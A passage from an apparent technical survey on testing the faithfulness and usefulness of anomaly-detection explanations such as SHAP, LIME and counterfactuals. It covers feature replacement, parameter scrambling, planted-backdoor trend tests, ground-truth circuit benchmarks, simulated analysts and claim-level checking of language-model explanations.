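| Worst-rebuilt feature only | 0.0197 | 0.0197 | 0.0011 | 0.0005 |
| Chosen with SHAP | 0.0173 | 0.0173 | 0.0006 | 0.0003 |
| Chosen with LIME | 0.0189 | 0.0187 | 0.0023 | 0.0004 |
| Chosen at random | 0.0181 | 0.0182 | 0.0017 | 0.0004 |

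Replacing the features chosen with SHAP left the lowest score in every column. On the card data, though, replacing SHAP's features lowered the score by 31%, compared with 28% for random features. LIME did worse than random, at 25%. Without the comparison with random features, LIME's reduction would have looked like evidence of faithfulness.

On the network data, replacing features with their averages raised the score for every method, including SHAP. Antwarg and colleagues report that SHAP significantly reduced the score on both datasets with both kinds of replacement, which doesn't match their figures. An average value can be ordinary on its own but inconsistent with the rest of the case, like a reading of 20 next to a reading of 0.

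### Scrambling the detector's parameters

Another test checks whether the explanation depends on the detector at all. The researcher replaces the detector's learned parameters with random ones and explains the same case again. If the explanation barely changes, it may reflect the data or the explanation method more than the detector.

The two-sensor detector rebuilds both readings as their average, so its parameters are the weights 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose scrambling changes them to 0.9 and 0.1. The detector now rebuilds (4, 0) as (3.6, 3.6), and the squared errors are 0.16 for A and 12.96 for B, instead of 4 for each. The explanation has changed, so it passes the test. The rules that Feng derived from training data would fail, because no change to the detector can affect them.

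Passing the test shows that an explanation depends on the parameters, but not that it describes their effect correctly. An explainer that swapped the two sensors' errors by mistake would also pass, since its output would change too.

A faithful explanation can also fail this test, because a reconstruction detector still compares its output with the original input after scrambling. If a scrambled autoencoder rebuilds every feature as roughly 0, each feature's error is roughly its own value squared. One reading of 100 among readings close to 1 will dominate the score before and after scrambling, so a faithful explainer should highlight it both times.

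### Following a gradual change

He and colleagues designed three "trend tests" to avoid damaged inputs. Each test gradually changes the model or the input and checks whether the explanation changes accordingly.

The evolving-model test resembles scrambling in reverse. It starts with random parameters and saves copies of the model as training proceeds. The model's error falls quickly at first and then levels off. The explanations should also change a lot early in training and then settle.

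The other two tests use a backdoor, a pattern that researchers teach a model to associate with a particular output. He and colleagues put a small white square in the corner of some training images and trained the model to give all of them the same label. One test saves copies of the model as it learns the backdoor. The explanations should highlight more of the square as the model becomes more confident in the planted label. The other test uses a model that has already learned the backdoor and reveals the square in stages, from 10% to 100%.

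Each result is the correlation between the trend in the model and the trend in the explanations. For models trained on the small photographs, the best three of ten explainers had average correlations between 0.62 and 0.71 over the three tests. One of these was Integrated Gradients, which still needs a reference input because it adds up the effects of small changes from that input to the real one.

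The three tests can give conflicting results. He and colleagues illustrate the tests with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels where a small change would affect the output most. The maps had a correlation of 0.979 in an example where the model learned the backdoor, but −0.880 in an example where the square appeared in stages. They therefore look for explainers that do well on all three tests.

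A planted backdoor provides a feature that the model is known to use, but the researcher has to train an altered copy of the model to get it. The explainer may perform differently on the original model's ordinary decisions. The model may also learn only part of the backdoor's trigger, in which case a faithful explanation would highlight only that part and receive a lower score. Partial learning is less likely with the simple patterns that He and colleagues recommend, which other methods can recover from the model.

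### Repeating the explanation on near-identical cases

If two cases are almost the same and the detector treats them alike, their explanations should be similar. Otherwise, a technician might replace sensor A today and sensor B tomorrow because of a hundredth of a degree. To test this, a researcher makes small changes to a case, explains each altered copy, and compares the change in the explanation with the change in the case. Jakubowski and colleagues measured the worst ratio among ten altered copies:

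$$\mu_S = \max_{j} \frac{\|g(x) - g(x_j)\|}{\|x - x_j\|}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of attributions for the original case, scaled so their absolute values sum to 1, and $x_j$ is an altered copy. Lower values are better.

SHAP was the most stable explainer on most of the detectors. LIME became much less stable when the researchers limited it to 10 of the 42 variables. Counterfactuals were unstable, probably because the search that produces them is partly random.

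The two sensors show how this can happen with valid counterfactuals. Lowering A to 0 and raising B to 4 are equally good ways to make (4, 0) normal. A search might find the first for the original case and the second for a copy that differs by 0.1 degrees. After scaling, the attributions would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so the ratio would be about 14. Both explanations represent the detector accurately, but a user who saw only one would miss the other way to make the case normal.

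Stability can't establish faithfulness, because an explainer that always attributes everything to sensor A would have a perfect stability score of 0. If the detector's behaviour changes abruptly between two similar cases, a faithful explanation has to change abruptly too.

Antwarg and colleagues tested another kind of robustness by replacing one feature with random noise throughout the data, retraining the autoencoder and measuring how prominently the noise appeared in the explanations. It was significantly less prominent with SHAP than with LIME on both datasets (p < 0.001). They considered this an advantage of SHAP, reasoning that noise shouldn't explain an anomaly. But an autoencoder is trained to reconstruct every feature, including the noise, which it can't predict from the other features. The noise may therefore contribute a large part of the anomaly score, and if it does, leaving it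 out makes the explanation less faithful, even though it seems more plausible.

### Explaining a departure from an expected value

Some detectors predict a value and raise an alert when the observed value is very different. The user then wants to know why the two differ, not just why the model made its prediction. Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues argue in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation* that LIME and SHAP don't explain this difference.

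In a simple example, a model predicts 2 units of energy for every degree of heating. It predicts 10 units for 5 degrees, but the meter shows 14. LIME's slope is 2, which describes the model correctly. The slope would still be 2 if the meter had shown 6, although the building would then have used less energy than predicted instead of more.

Idé and colleagues also tried applying both methods to the difference between the prediction and the observation. This doesn't help, because subtracting a fixed observation from every prediction changes neither the slopes nor the SHAP values. The SHAP values stay the same because the same number is subtracted from the predictions for the case and the reference.

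Their alternative, likelihood compensation, looks for a small correction $\delta$ to the inputs that would make the observation normal. For a single case, it minimises

$$\frac{[y - f(x + \delta)]^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2 + \nu\|\delta\|_1$$

where $y$ is the observed value, $f(x+\delta)$ is the prediction for the corrected inputs and $\sigma^2$ is the model's uncertainty near this case. The first term brings the prediction closer to the observation. The second keeps the correction small, and the third reduces minor corrections to exactly zero, so that only a few inputs remain. If we ignore these two penalties, the correction for the heating example is +2 degrees when the meter shows 14 and −2 degrees when it shows 6.

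The criticism of LIME and SHAP holds for the plain difference, but not for every anomaly score. If the score is the squared difference, $(y - 2x)^2$, its slope at 5 degrees is −16 when the meter shows 14 and +16 when it shows 6, so LIME would distinguish the two cases. An explainer's results therefore depend partly on which of the detector's outputs the researcher gives it. Even so, a slope of −16 is harder to act on than a correction of 2 degrees.

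Idé and colleagues tested their method on a model that predicted the energy use of an office building in India from the weather, the time and the day of the week. For an anomaly around Thursday, 19 October 2017, the method highlighted the time of day and the inputs for Saturday and Sunday. The building's energy use had looked like that of a weekend. The 19th was a national holiday, which the model had no input for, so the researchers concluded that the equipment was probably fine and the model lacked a full calendar. The explanation helped them find the cause, but someone still had to know about the holiday.

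They report that building professionals greatly appreciated these insights, but didn't measure whether the professionals diagnosed anomalies better with them. They had also set the two penalties to give the number and size of corrections that the domain experts preferred. This is reasonable when designing a product, but it means the experts were partly approving their own preferences.

Likelihood compensation doesn't identify the broken sensor either. Suppose a model predicts sensor A's reading from sensor B's, assuming the two agree. When A reads 4 and B reads 0, the correction is +4 to B. If the model predicts B from A instead, the correction is −4 to A. The method corrects only inputs, so which sensor appears in the explanation depends on which one the model was set up to predict.

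### What the warranty experts established

Antwarg and colleagues also tested their SHAP method with domain experts at a large car manufacturer. An autoencoder searched 15,000 warranty claims, each with 1,000 features, for signs of fraud or human error. The experts received the 114 most anomalous claims, with a coloured table of the features that contributed to each anomaly or offset it, and were asked to decide which claims deserved further inspection.

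The researchers interviewed four of the experts afterwards. The experts said the explanations showed clearly where to start, and helped more with complicated claims than simple ones. It took them a day to get used to the display. In over 85% of the claims, the first one to three features were enough to explain the anomaly.

The participants were experts doing their own work, which is rare in this literature. But nobody reviewed the same claims without explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations improved or sped up their decisions. The experts might have found the same features from the raw errors or their existing system. The 85% figure doesn't establish faithfulness either, because an expert can be convinced by a reason that didn't affect the autoencoder's output.

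The researchers tested correctness separately, on artificial data where one feature should equal the sum of two others. They broke this relationship in 5,000 records and checked whether the explanations included the right features. Only seven explanations missed one, and these became correct when the researchers gave SHAP more background examples. However, an explanation had to include all three features to count as correct, whichever one the researchers had altered. By the same standard, an explanation that named both temperature sensors would be correct.

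### SHAP and TreeInterpreter on cloud jobs

SHAP's mathematical guarantees don't ensure that it finds the input that changed. *Evaluating Tree Explanation Methods for Anomaly Reasoning* (Sharma, Mirzan and colleagues, 2020) compared SHAP with TreeInterpreter, a simpler method without SHAP's consistency guarantee. TreeInterpreter follows a case down a decision tree and credits each feature with the change in the prediction at each split on that feature. It uses only the order in which features appear along that path, while SHAP averages over many orders.

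The model was a random forest, a collection of decision trees, trained to predict how long database queries would take. It is a supervised model, but the researchers used it to explain unusual running times in cloud computing. They changed one of three system settings in a query's record, explained the prediction before and after, and compared the two sets of attributions by subtraction. The altered setting should show the largest difference. They repeated the comparison with pairs of real runs that differed in one setting.

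| Test | SHAP, correct setting first | TreeInterpreter, correct setting first | SHAP, in top three | TreeInterpreter, in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered records | 61% | 82% | 86% | 97% |
| Pairs of real runs | 64% | 76% | 88% | 96% |

SHAP also took 3.44 seconds per case, about 60 times as long as TreeInterpreter.

In the altered records, only one input had changed, so only that input could have changed the prediction. SHAP still ranked another feature first in 39% of cases. The two-sensor example suggests how this can happen. With the reference (2, 2), SHAP assigns the sensors 0 and 0 for the readings (0, 0), and 4 and 4 for (4, 0). Subtracting the first pair of attributions from the second divides the change equally between the sensors, although only A's reading changed. If SHAP had used the original readings (0, 0) as its reference, it would have attributed the whole change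 to A. The comparison is therefore good evidence against subtracting SHAP explanations that share a general reference, but weaker evidence against SHAP itself.

### Whether the tests agree

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on evaluating explanations automatically and sorted their metrics into 41 groups. The metrics measure different qualities, including faithfulness, stability and brevity, so an explainer can do well on one and badly on another. In the cold-rolling study, limiting LIME to 10 variables made its explanations shorter but less stable.

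Different tests of faithfulness can also give conflicting results. He and colleagues found that, on simple images of handwritten digits, the same three explainers did best on both the replacement tests and the trend tests. On more complex photographs, those three still did best on the trend tests, but the replacement tests showed little difference between the explainers, and random removal beat most of them.

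Small variations on one test can change which explanation method scores best. In *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa compared SHAP, LIME and plain reconstruction errors on a model that separates normal from abnormal heartbeats using an autoencoder with a small classifier on top. They perturbed the recordings by increasing amounts and measured how much accuracy the model lost.

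The test had nine versions, which combined three ways of distributing the disturbance with three ways of setting its size. The disturbance was strongest in the parts of the recording that the explainer rated most important, strongest in the parts it rated least important, or limited to the most important fifth. Its size was based on the heartbeat itself, a typical heartbeat of the same class, or a typical heartbeat of the opposite class. Each version was run separately on normal and abnormal heartbeats.

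| Heartbeats | Versions where SHAP did best | LIME | Reconstruction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Normal | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Many of the differences were tiny. In one version, SHAP beat LIME by 0.4029 to 0.4027.

Mozolewski and colleagues prefer the versions of the test that separate the three explainers most clearly, and SHAP came first in all three versions they highlight for this reason. But a test can separate explainers clearly and still rank them wrongly. If a version happened to damage the recordings in a way that favoured one explainer, it would also produce a wide gap and so meet the same criterion.

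## Scoring explanations against known causes and simulated analysts

When tests of faithfulness disagree, researchers can check explanations against the known cause or location of an anomaly, called a ground-truth explanation. They can obtain one by causing the anomaly themselves, simulating a system they fully understand, or asking experts to mark what is wrong.

### Where the known causes come from

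The easiest way to cause an anomaly is to alter values in a dataset, as Feng did with one to three features at a time. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) uses artificial data with strongly correlated features. Each anomaly deviates on a random subset of these features, and a correct explanation should rank that subset first.

The altered value may not match anything the detector computes. Suppose a researcher alters only temperature sensor A, but the detector's score depends equally on sensors A and B. An explainer that faithfully divides the score equally between them would be graded as less accurate.

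Faults in a running system are more realistic. For *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) ran the same workload on storage clusters for 18 hours at a time and recorded 171 metrics every minute. During some runs they disconnected disks, cut servers off from the network or killed storage processes. The 215 recordings include labels for the metrics of each component they targeted and a written description of the fault. The description could help in checking written explanations.

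The labels cover only the root cause, but a server failure affects metrics across the whole system. If a detector reacts to a healthy server that is doing the failed server's work, an explanation that highlights the healthy server would be faithful and might be useful to an engineer, but it wouldn't match the labels.

Experts can also annotate anomalies that nobody planned, as the technicians did for Sipple and Youssef, but this takes a lot of their time. *Financial Audit Assistance using Misinformation Detection and Explanation* (2026), which looks for companies with suspicious financial statements, replaces manually written reference explanations with automatically generated "silver standard" ones. This allows a much larger dataset, but an explainer may score well by making the same mistakes as the program that wrote the reference explanations.

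### Precision and overlap

Suppose a pump has a worn bearing, and the known signs are high vibration and high oil temperature. An explainer ranks the pump's five readings in this order: vibration, room temperature, oil temperature, flow, power.

Precision among the top $k$ features is the share of them that are true causes. If $E_k$ is the set of the first $k$ features and $T$ is the set of true causes, then

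$$\text{precision at } k = \frac{|E_k \cap T|}{k}$$

The pump explanation has a precision of 1 for the top feature, 1/2 for the top two and 2/3 for the top three.

If the pump had only one true cause, even a perfect explainer would have a precision of 1/3 among its top three. Researchers can avoid this by setting $k$ to the number of true causes, although an analyst with a real alert wouldn't know that number. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) sets $k$ this way for artificial anomalies and counts how often the top $k$ features match the true ones exactly. The pump explanation fails that test because its top two features include only one of the two causes. The paper also gives partial credit by dividing the number of features in both sets by the number in either, which is 1/3 for the pump.

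For images, the same calculation with pixels is called intersection over union. If $H$ is the highlighted region and $D$ is the region an expert marked as defective, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|H \cap D|}{|H \cup D|}$$

Suppose a scratch covers 20 pixels and a heatmap highlights 30 pixels, 15 of them on the scratch. Together the two regions cover 35 pixels, so the overlap is 15/35, or 0.43. With a stricter cut-off, the same heatmap highlights only 12 pixels, all on the scratch, and the overlap rises to 12/20, or 0.6.

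*Can I trust my anomaly detection system?* (2024) scores LIME explanations of an image detector by how well they overlap with defects that experts marked, using the cut-off that gives the best overlap. Finding that cut-off requires the experts' markings, so an operator looking at a new part may see a less accurate region than the score suggests.

### Faults in digital circuits

In *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth*, Antwarg Friedman, Galed and colleagues (2024) object to using altered features as the known cause of an anomaly, because this ignores relationships between features. They instead derived the causes from digital circuits, where every relationship is explicit.

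A digital circuit passes zeros and ones through a network of gates. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and a NAND gate outputs the opposite. The researchers took four standard circuits with 5 to 14 inputs and made four faulty versions of each by replacing one gate with its opposite. They listed the outputs for every combination of inputs. A combination counts as an anomaly if the faulty circuit and the original give different outputs.

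One of their examples uses the smallest circuit, C17. Inputs $i_2$ to $i_5$ are all 0, and the fault is in gate $z_4$.

| Gate | Inputs | Healthy circuit | Faulty circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_2$ | $i_3$ NAND $i_4$ | 1 | 1 |
| $z_3$ | $z_2$ NAND $i_2$ | 1 | 1 |
| $z_4$ | $i_5$ NAND $z_2$ (faulty: AND) | 1 | 0 |
| $o_2$ | $z_4$ NAND $z_3$ | 0 | 1 |

To find the true cause, an algorithm works backwards from the wrong output, $o_2$. At each gate, it flips one input at a time and keeps those that change the gate's output. If no single input does, it tries pairs, and so on.

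At $o_2$, flipping $z_4$ changes the output to 0, but flipping $z_3$ leaves it at 1, so the algorithm moves on to $z_4$. There, flipping $i_5$ changes the output and flipping $z_2$ doesn't, so the known cause is $i_5$.

This answer explains why the faulty circuit outputs 1, but not why that output is anomalous. If $i_5$ were 1, the faulty circuit would output 0 and the healthy one would output 1, so the case would still be an anomaly. Changing $i_2$ to 1 would make both circuits output 1 and hide the fault. A correct counterfactual explanation could therefore name $i_2$ and get no credit. Neither input shows that gate $z_4$ needs replacing, and Antwarg Friedman and colleagues state that they aim to find the influential inputs, not the broken component.

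### How the explainers scored

The benchmark has three measures of correctness, all of which are higher for better explanations. The pump shows how they differ.

| Measure | Calculation for one explanation | Pump |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the position of the first true cause | 1 |
| Average precision | The mean of the precision at each true cause's position | (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83 |
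| R-precision | Precision at $k$, with $k$ equal to the number of true causes | 0.5 |

The researchers tested LIME and two ways of approximating SHAP values, Kernel SHAP and Sampling SHAP. Their detector was a simplified stand-in for an autoencoder that maps the healthy circuit's table to the faulty one's. These are the average scores for reciprocal rank and R-precision.

| Circuit (inputs) | Kernel SHAP | Sampling SHAP | LIME |
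|---|---|---|---|
| C17 (5) | 0.919, 0.803 | 0.902, 0.787 | 0.655, 0.506 |
| 74182 (9) | 0.921, 0.646 | 0.915, 0.692 | 0.654, 0.450 |
| 74283 (9) | 0.894, 0.680 | 0.889, 0.653 | 0.737, 0.504 |
| 74181 (14) | 0.862, 0.634 | 0.820, 0.687 | 0.197, 0.117 |

LIME did significantly worse than both SHAP methods on reciprocal rank, and the two SHAP methods didn't differ significantly. The SHAP methods usually ranked a true cause at or near the top. But on the three larger circuits, roughly a third of the features they ranked highly enough to count were wrong, so an analyst would need to treat the rest of the list more carefully than the first entry.

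The results don't include a random ranking as a baseline, which would be useful for circuits this small. If two of five inputs were true causes, a random order would have an average reciprocal rank of 0.64, so LIME's 0.655 on C17 may be little better than chance, depending on how many true causes each case had.

For robustness, Antwarg Friedman and colleagues added two, four or six irrelevant inputs and used a measure called equalized loss of accuracy:

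$$\text{ELA}_x = \frac{100 - A_x}{A_0}$$

Here $A_0$ is the R-precision as a percentage without irrelevant inputs, and $A_x$ is the R-precision with $x$ of them. Lower values are better.

This measure combines the effect of noise with how good the explainer was to begin with. If irrelevant inputs have no effect, an explainer with an R-precision of 80% scores 0.25, and one with an R-precision of 50% scores 1. The table's first column gives the score each explainer would get if noise had no effect, calculated from the correctness results. These scores are approximate because the researchers tuned the number of background examples separately for the two tests.

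| Circuit and explainer | If noise had no effect | 2 irrelevant inputs | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C17, Kernel SHAP | 0.245 | 0.239 | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| C17, LIME | 0.976 | 0.961 | 1.023 | 1.041 |
| 74182, Kernel SHAP | 0.548 | 0.423 | 0.413 | 0.413 |
| 74182, LIME | 1.222 | 1.219 | 2.203 | 2.206 |

On the C17 circuit, LIME's values are about four times as high as Kernel SHAP's, but nearly all of that gap existed before the researchers added noise. On the 74182 circuit, four irrelevant inputs did ruin LIME's explanations, with an implied R-precision of about 1%. The researchers conclude that noise harmed LIME's explanations in all cases, but the evidence is much stronger for 74182 than for C17.

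### Annotated attacks and defects

In *GTX*, Ji, Xue and colleagues collected five datasets with annotations from real or realistic tasks. HAI, SWaT and WADI contain sensor readings from test facilities for power generation, water treatment and water distribution. Each recording includes attacks on specific equipment at known times, such as altering sensor readings or the flow of water. MVTec contains photographs of products with the defects marked pixel by pixel. The fifth dataset, SQuAD, is about answering questions from a text, not anomaly detection.

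True causes are rare in these datasets. In HAI, an attack involves on average one of the 86 features, and even in MVTec, defects cover only about 4% of the pixels. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure. In one HAI test, an explainer classified 97% of features correctly but missed 89% of the true causes.

In the next table, the first number is the percentage of true causes that the explainer missed, and the second is the percentage of irrelevant features that it highlighted. "Gradient" is the method behind the saliency maps that He and colleagues tested.

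| Dataset | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAI | 87, 6 | 89, 1 | 74, 19 | 48, 53 |
| SWaT | 66, 31 | 66, 53 | 63, 37 | 51, 53 |
| WADI | 46, 31 | 71, 33 | 55, 44 | 79, 18 |
| MVTec | 79, 14 | 85, 10 | 57, 28 | 73, 18 |

The share of true causes missed and the share of irrelevant features highlighted are more informative together than the missed causes alone, which Ji and colleagues emphasise. An explainer that highlights a random 30% of features will miss 70% of the true causes and highlight 30% of the irrelevant features, so the two errors add up to 100%. For 13 of the 16 results in the table, the sum is between 90% and 104%, which is close to guessing, even though the researchers used the annotations to choose the cut-off for what counted as highlighted.

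These results do not show that all four explainers are useless. The models for the three industrial datasets were classifiers trained on labelled attacks. Ji and colleagues trained every model for only five passes over the data, with a very low learning rate, because they wanted to demonstrate the datasets rather than build good models. A model that has learned little may rely on almost any feature, and a faithful explanation of it would then look random.

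### Who is responsible for a miss

When an explanation misses the known cause, either the explainer incorrectly identified what the detector used, or the detector used something other than that cause. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) discusses this ambiguity. A footnote in *GTX* distinguishes explaining patterns in the data from explaining patterns that a model has learned, and the scores in *GTX* measure the first.

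The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that an annotated region depends on the image and its correct label, but not on the model. So if two detectors flag a product for different reasons, a faithful explanation of at least one of them will lose points.

According to DFKI, such comparisons assume that a model with accurate outputs must be using the intended reasons. The Clever Hans effect, in which a model produces accurate outputs for unintended reasons, is a counterexample.

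Agreement with an anomaly's true type measures whether the detector and its explanation together get the right answer, but some papers treat it as evidence that the explanation reflects what drove the detector. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) describes a detector that attributes each anomaly to either a "logical" fault, such as the wrong number of parts, or a "structural" one. Its attributions match the true type for 73.8% of anomalies on average, which the paper presents as evidence of faithfulness. But if the detector flagged a missing screw, a logical fault, because of an odd shadow, the faithful attribution would be "structural" and would count as a mistake.

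### A detector with known reasoning

Researchers can separate the two by testing the explainer on a detector whose workings they already know. DFKI lists several kinds that researchers have used, including linear models, decision trees and small neural networks with parameters set by hand.

Suppose a researcher writes this detector for the pump:

$$\text{score} = 3v + o$$

Here $v$ is how far the vibration is above normal and $o$ is how far the oil temperature is above normal. The detector does not use the room temperature.

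An engineer now tampers with the room thermometer so that it reads 5 units too high. At the same time, vibration happens to be 2 units above normal and oil temperature 1 unit above. The score is 7, which raises an alert. Vibration contributes 6 and oil temperature 1.

One explainer reports these contributions. Another simply ranks the readings by how far they are from normal, without using the detector at all.

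| Explainer | Ranks first | Precision against the engineer's fault | Precision against the detector's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the contributions | Vibration | 0 | 1 |
| Ranks readings by distance from normal | Room temperature | 1 | 0 |

When the researcher scores explanations against the known cause, the faithful explainer fails and the unfaithful one gets full marks. Using that standard alone would lead the researcher to choose the wrong explainer. With both standards, the researcher can see that the faithful explainer is fine and that the detector needs to take the room thermometer into account.

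*The Blame Problem* notes that this approach requires researchers to define the true importance separately for each class of model. For logistic regression, a common definition is an input's weight multiplied by its value. This definition treats zero as the reference value, so a temperature of 20 with a weight of 2 gets an importance of 40 even if 20 degrees is normal.

The result also depends heavily on how the researcher compares an explanation with the truth. In the example, the true contributions of vibration, oil temperature and room temperature are (6, 1, 0). An explanation of (3, 0.5, 0) has the right order and proportions, while (5, 0, 1) assigns a contribution to room temperature, which the detector does not use. The second explanation is still closer to the truth by Euclidean distance, at 1.73 compared with 3.04, but a researcher who compared rankings would prefer the first.

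An explainer that passes on a simple detector may still fail on a complicated one, so the test is better for ruling out explainers than for proving they work on the detector someone plans to deploy.

### Showing features to a simulated analyst

Even a faithful explanation may not help an analyst reach a decision. In *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues measure how much of a record an analyst must read before recognising an anomaly. Their explanations are ordered lists of features. The analyst starts with the first feature and adds one at a time until the evidence is convincing.

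Because experiments with people on thousands of datasets would be impractical, a classifier plays the analyst. The researchers train it on labelled normal and anomalous cases, so that it can estimate the probability that a case is normal from any subset of its features. They then count the features it needs before this probability falls to a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{MFP} = \min\{\,i : P(\text{normal} \mid \text{first } i \text{ features}) \le \tau\,\}$$

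MFP stands for minimum feature prefix, and lower is better. Because nobody knows how certain a real analyst would want to be, the researchers average the result over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

For the worn pump, imagine two explanations that put the same five readings in different orders. After each reading, the simulated analyst gives these probabilities that the pump is normal:

| Readings shown | First explanation | Probability | Second explanation | Probability |
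|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Room temperature | 0.85 | Vibration | 0.40 |
| 2 | Flow | 0.60 | Oil temperature | 0.15 |
| 3 | Power | 0.35 | Power | 0.08 |
| 4 | Vibration | 0.18 | Flow | 0.06 |
| 5 | Oil temperature | 0.05 | Room temperature | 0.05 |

With the first explanation, the analyst needs four readings at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.2, and five at 0.1, for an average of 4.33. With the second, the analyst needs two readings at 0.3 and 0.2, and three at 0.1, for an average of 2.33, which is two fewer.

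### What the simulated analyst showed

Siddiqui and colleagues made over 10,000 test datasets from seven existing ones by treating some classes as normal and others as anomalies. They used a density-based detector and explained the anomalies it ranked in the top 10%. They compared two main ways of ordering the features. The "marginal" approach starts with the features that look most abnormal on their own. The "dropout" approach starts with the feature whose removal makes the case look most normal.

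Both approaches needed fewer features than a random order. Marginal was never significantly worse than dropout, and it was significantly better on four of the seven groups of datasets. On one of these, built from space shuttle data, dropout was closer to random than to the best possible result.

The researchers suggest that dropout gives a weak signal at the start. For example, if three of a pump's readings are extremely abnormal, removing any one of them leaves the other two, and the pump looks almost as abnormal as before. Dropout therefore barely distinguishes these three readings from the normal ones, even though each would be convincing evidence of an anomaly by itself. Explainers that rely on removing one feature at a time could have the same problem.

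On three groups of datasets, the marginal approach needed clearly more features than the best possible explanation. The explainer could have been at fault, or the detector might have scored the cases as anomalous for reasons that didn't matter to the analyst. To find out which, the researchers replaced the detector with the simulated analyst's own probabilities, so that the two matched exactly. The version of the marginal approach that accounts for combinations of features then performed almost as well as the best possible explanation on all but one group. Most of the shortfall had therefore come from the mismatch between detector and analyst, which a better explainer couldn't have fixed.

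On a larger dataset of network intrusions with 41 features, the simulated analyst needed only about one feature on average with the marginal approach.

MFP measures usefulness rather than faithfulness. The best possible explanation in these experiments came from searching the analyst's model for the most convincing features, without using the detector. An explainer could therefore score very well by showing analysts the features they find convincing, whether or not the detector relied on them.

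The count also covers only real anomalies. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that revealing features in this order may not help an analyst clear a normal case. An order chosen to make cases look abnormal might lead an analyst to act on more false alarms, and MFP would not measure this. They also assume that effort increases with the number of features shown, and that an analyst with enough time and all the features would always recognise an anomaly. The second assumption is doubtful for the warranty claims with 1,000 features that Antwarg and colleagues studied, or any case where the decisive evidence isn't in the record.

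### Simulated fraud analysts

*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) checked simulated users against professionals in reviewing online payments with help from a supervised fraud model. An earlier trial had found that explanations did not improve the professionals' decisions.

The simulated users were random forests. Each learned to recognise fraud from 1,000 payments and then judged another 500. It saw the payment's 112 features, the fraud model's score and, except in the control condition, an explanation with the six most important features. The measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions:

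$$\text{regret} = 1 - \frac{\text{realised revenue}}{\text{possible revenue}}$$

If perfect decisions would have earned $10,000 and the actual ones earned $9,300, regret is 0.07.

| Explanation | Fraud model alone | Simulated user | Simulated user without the payment's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeInterpreter | 0.102 | 0.071 | 0.072 |
| LIME | 0.164 | 0.103 | 0.152 |
| SHAP | 0.109 | 0.081 | 0.097 |
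| None (score only) | 0.133 | 0.097 | Not tested |

The differences between the simulated users who saw the payment's features were not statistically significant. Martin and colleagues conclude that the simulation matched the trial and could help researchers choose promising explainers before recruiting professionals.

Each row covers a different set of 500 payments, so the 0.071 for TreeInterpreter and the 0.097 for no explanation are not directly comparable. The fraud model alone also did better on the TreeInterpreter payments than on the payments with no explanation. Compared with the model alone, the simulated user reduced regret by 30% with TreeInterpreter, 37% with LIME, 26% with SHAP and 27% with no explanation. Most of the improvement therefore came from the payment's features, not the explanation.

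The match with the trial is also weaker than it sounds, because a small simulation can easily find no significant difference even when one exists. The professionals had their lowest average regret with the score alone, and the simulated users had theirs with TreeInterpreter, though neither result was conclusive.

For individual payments, the simulated users predicted the professionals' decisions about as well as the fraud model's score did. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, the simulated users' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.73 and the fraud score's from 0.70 to 0.73. Martin and colleagues suggest that real analysts may differ from the simulation because they have outside knowledge and lack the time to examine all the information.

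The last column of the table gives the simulated user's results without the payment's features. They were almost as good with TreeInterpreter and only slightly worse with SHAP, so analysts could perhaps save time by reading just the score and the explanation instead of the full record. LIME's explanations were less informative on their own, possibly because they used only 31 of the 112 features, compared with 104 for TreeInterpreter and 89 for SHAP.

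To see whether this would suit real analysts, the researchers asked three of them to rate from 0 to 4 how important each feature was to various reasons for judging a payment fraudulent or legitimate. The features in the explanations had an average importance of 2.05 to 2.21 for fraudulent payments, depending on the explainer, but only 1.22 to 1.28 for legitimate ones. The analysts explained that when a payment is legitimate, all the features can matter about equally. Six features may be enough to show that a payment is suspicious, but an analyst may need to check many more to clear it.

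## Checking written explanations claim by claim

Researchers can score a list of features by counting how many are right. To score a written explanation, they first have to identify its individual claims, because one sentence may contain a correct reading, a guess and a falsehood. Language models now write many explanations of anomalies, and their prose is just as fluent when they have no evidence for a claim.

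### Three claims about one alert

Suppose the two temperature sensors read (4, 0) and the detector raises an alert. A language model receives the readings and the alert, but nothing about how the detector works, and writes an explanation with three claims.

| Claim | Subject | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor A reads 4 degrees above sensor B. | The data | Compare it with the readings. It is true. |
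| Sunlight has warmed sensor A. | The cause | Inspect the room. The readings neither support this claim nor rule it out. |
| The detector raised the alert because 4 degrees is unusually warm for sensor A. | The detector | Change B to 4 and run the detector again. The score falls to 0 although A still reads 4, so the claim is false. |

The third claim, that the gap between the sensors was too large, had to be a guess. It could have been correct, but a technician reading the explanation couldn't have told whether it was.

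A single rating for the whole paragraph would hide these differences. The practitioners Okada and colleagues interviewed similarly wanted alert reports to be accurate and to state their assumptions.

### Splitting an explanation into claims

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyJev*, developed an automatic way to check claims about defects in product photographs. It works in four steps.

1. An image model receives a photograph and a prompt asking whether the product has a defect, what type it is and where. The model answers in free text.
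2. A small language model reads the answer and picks from fixed options to record what it claims. The options cover whether there is a defect, which type it is, whether the text gives a position, and which squares of a three-by-three grid that position includes.
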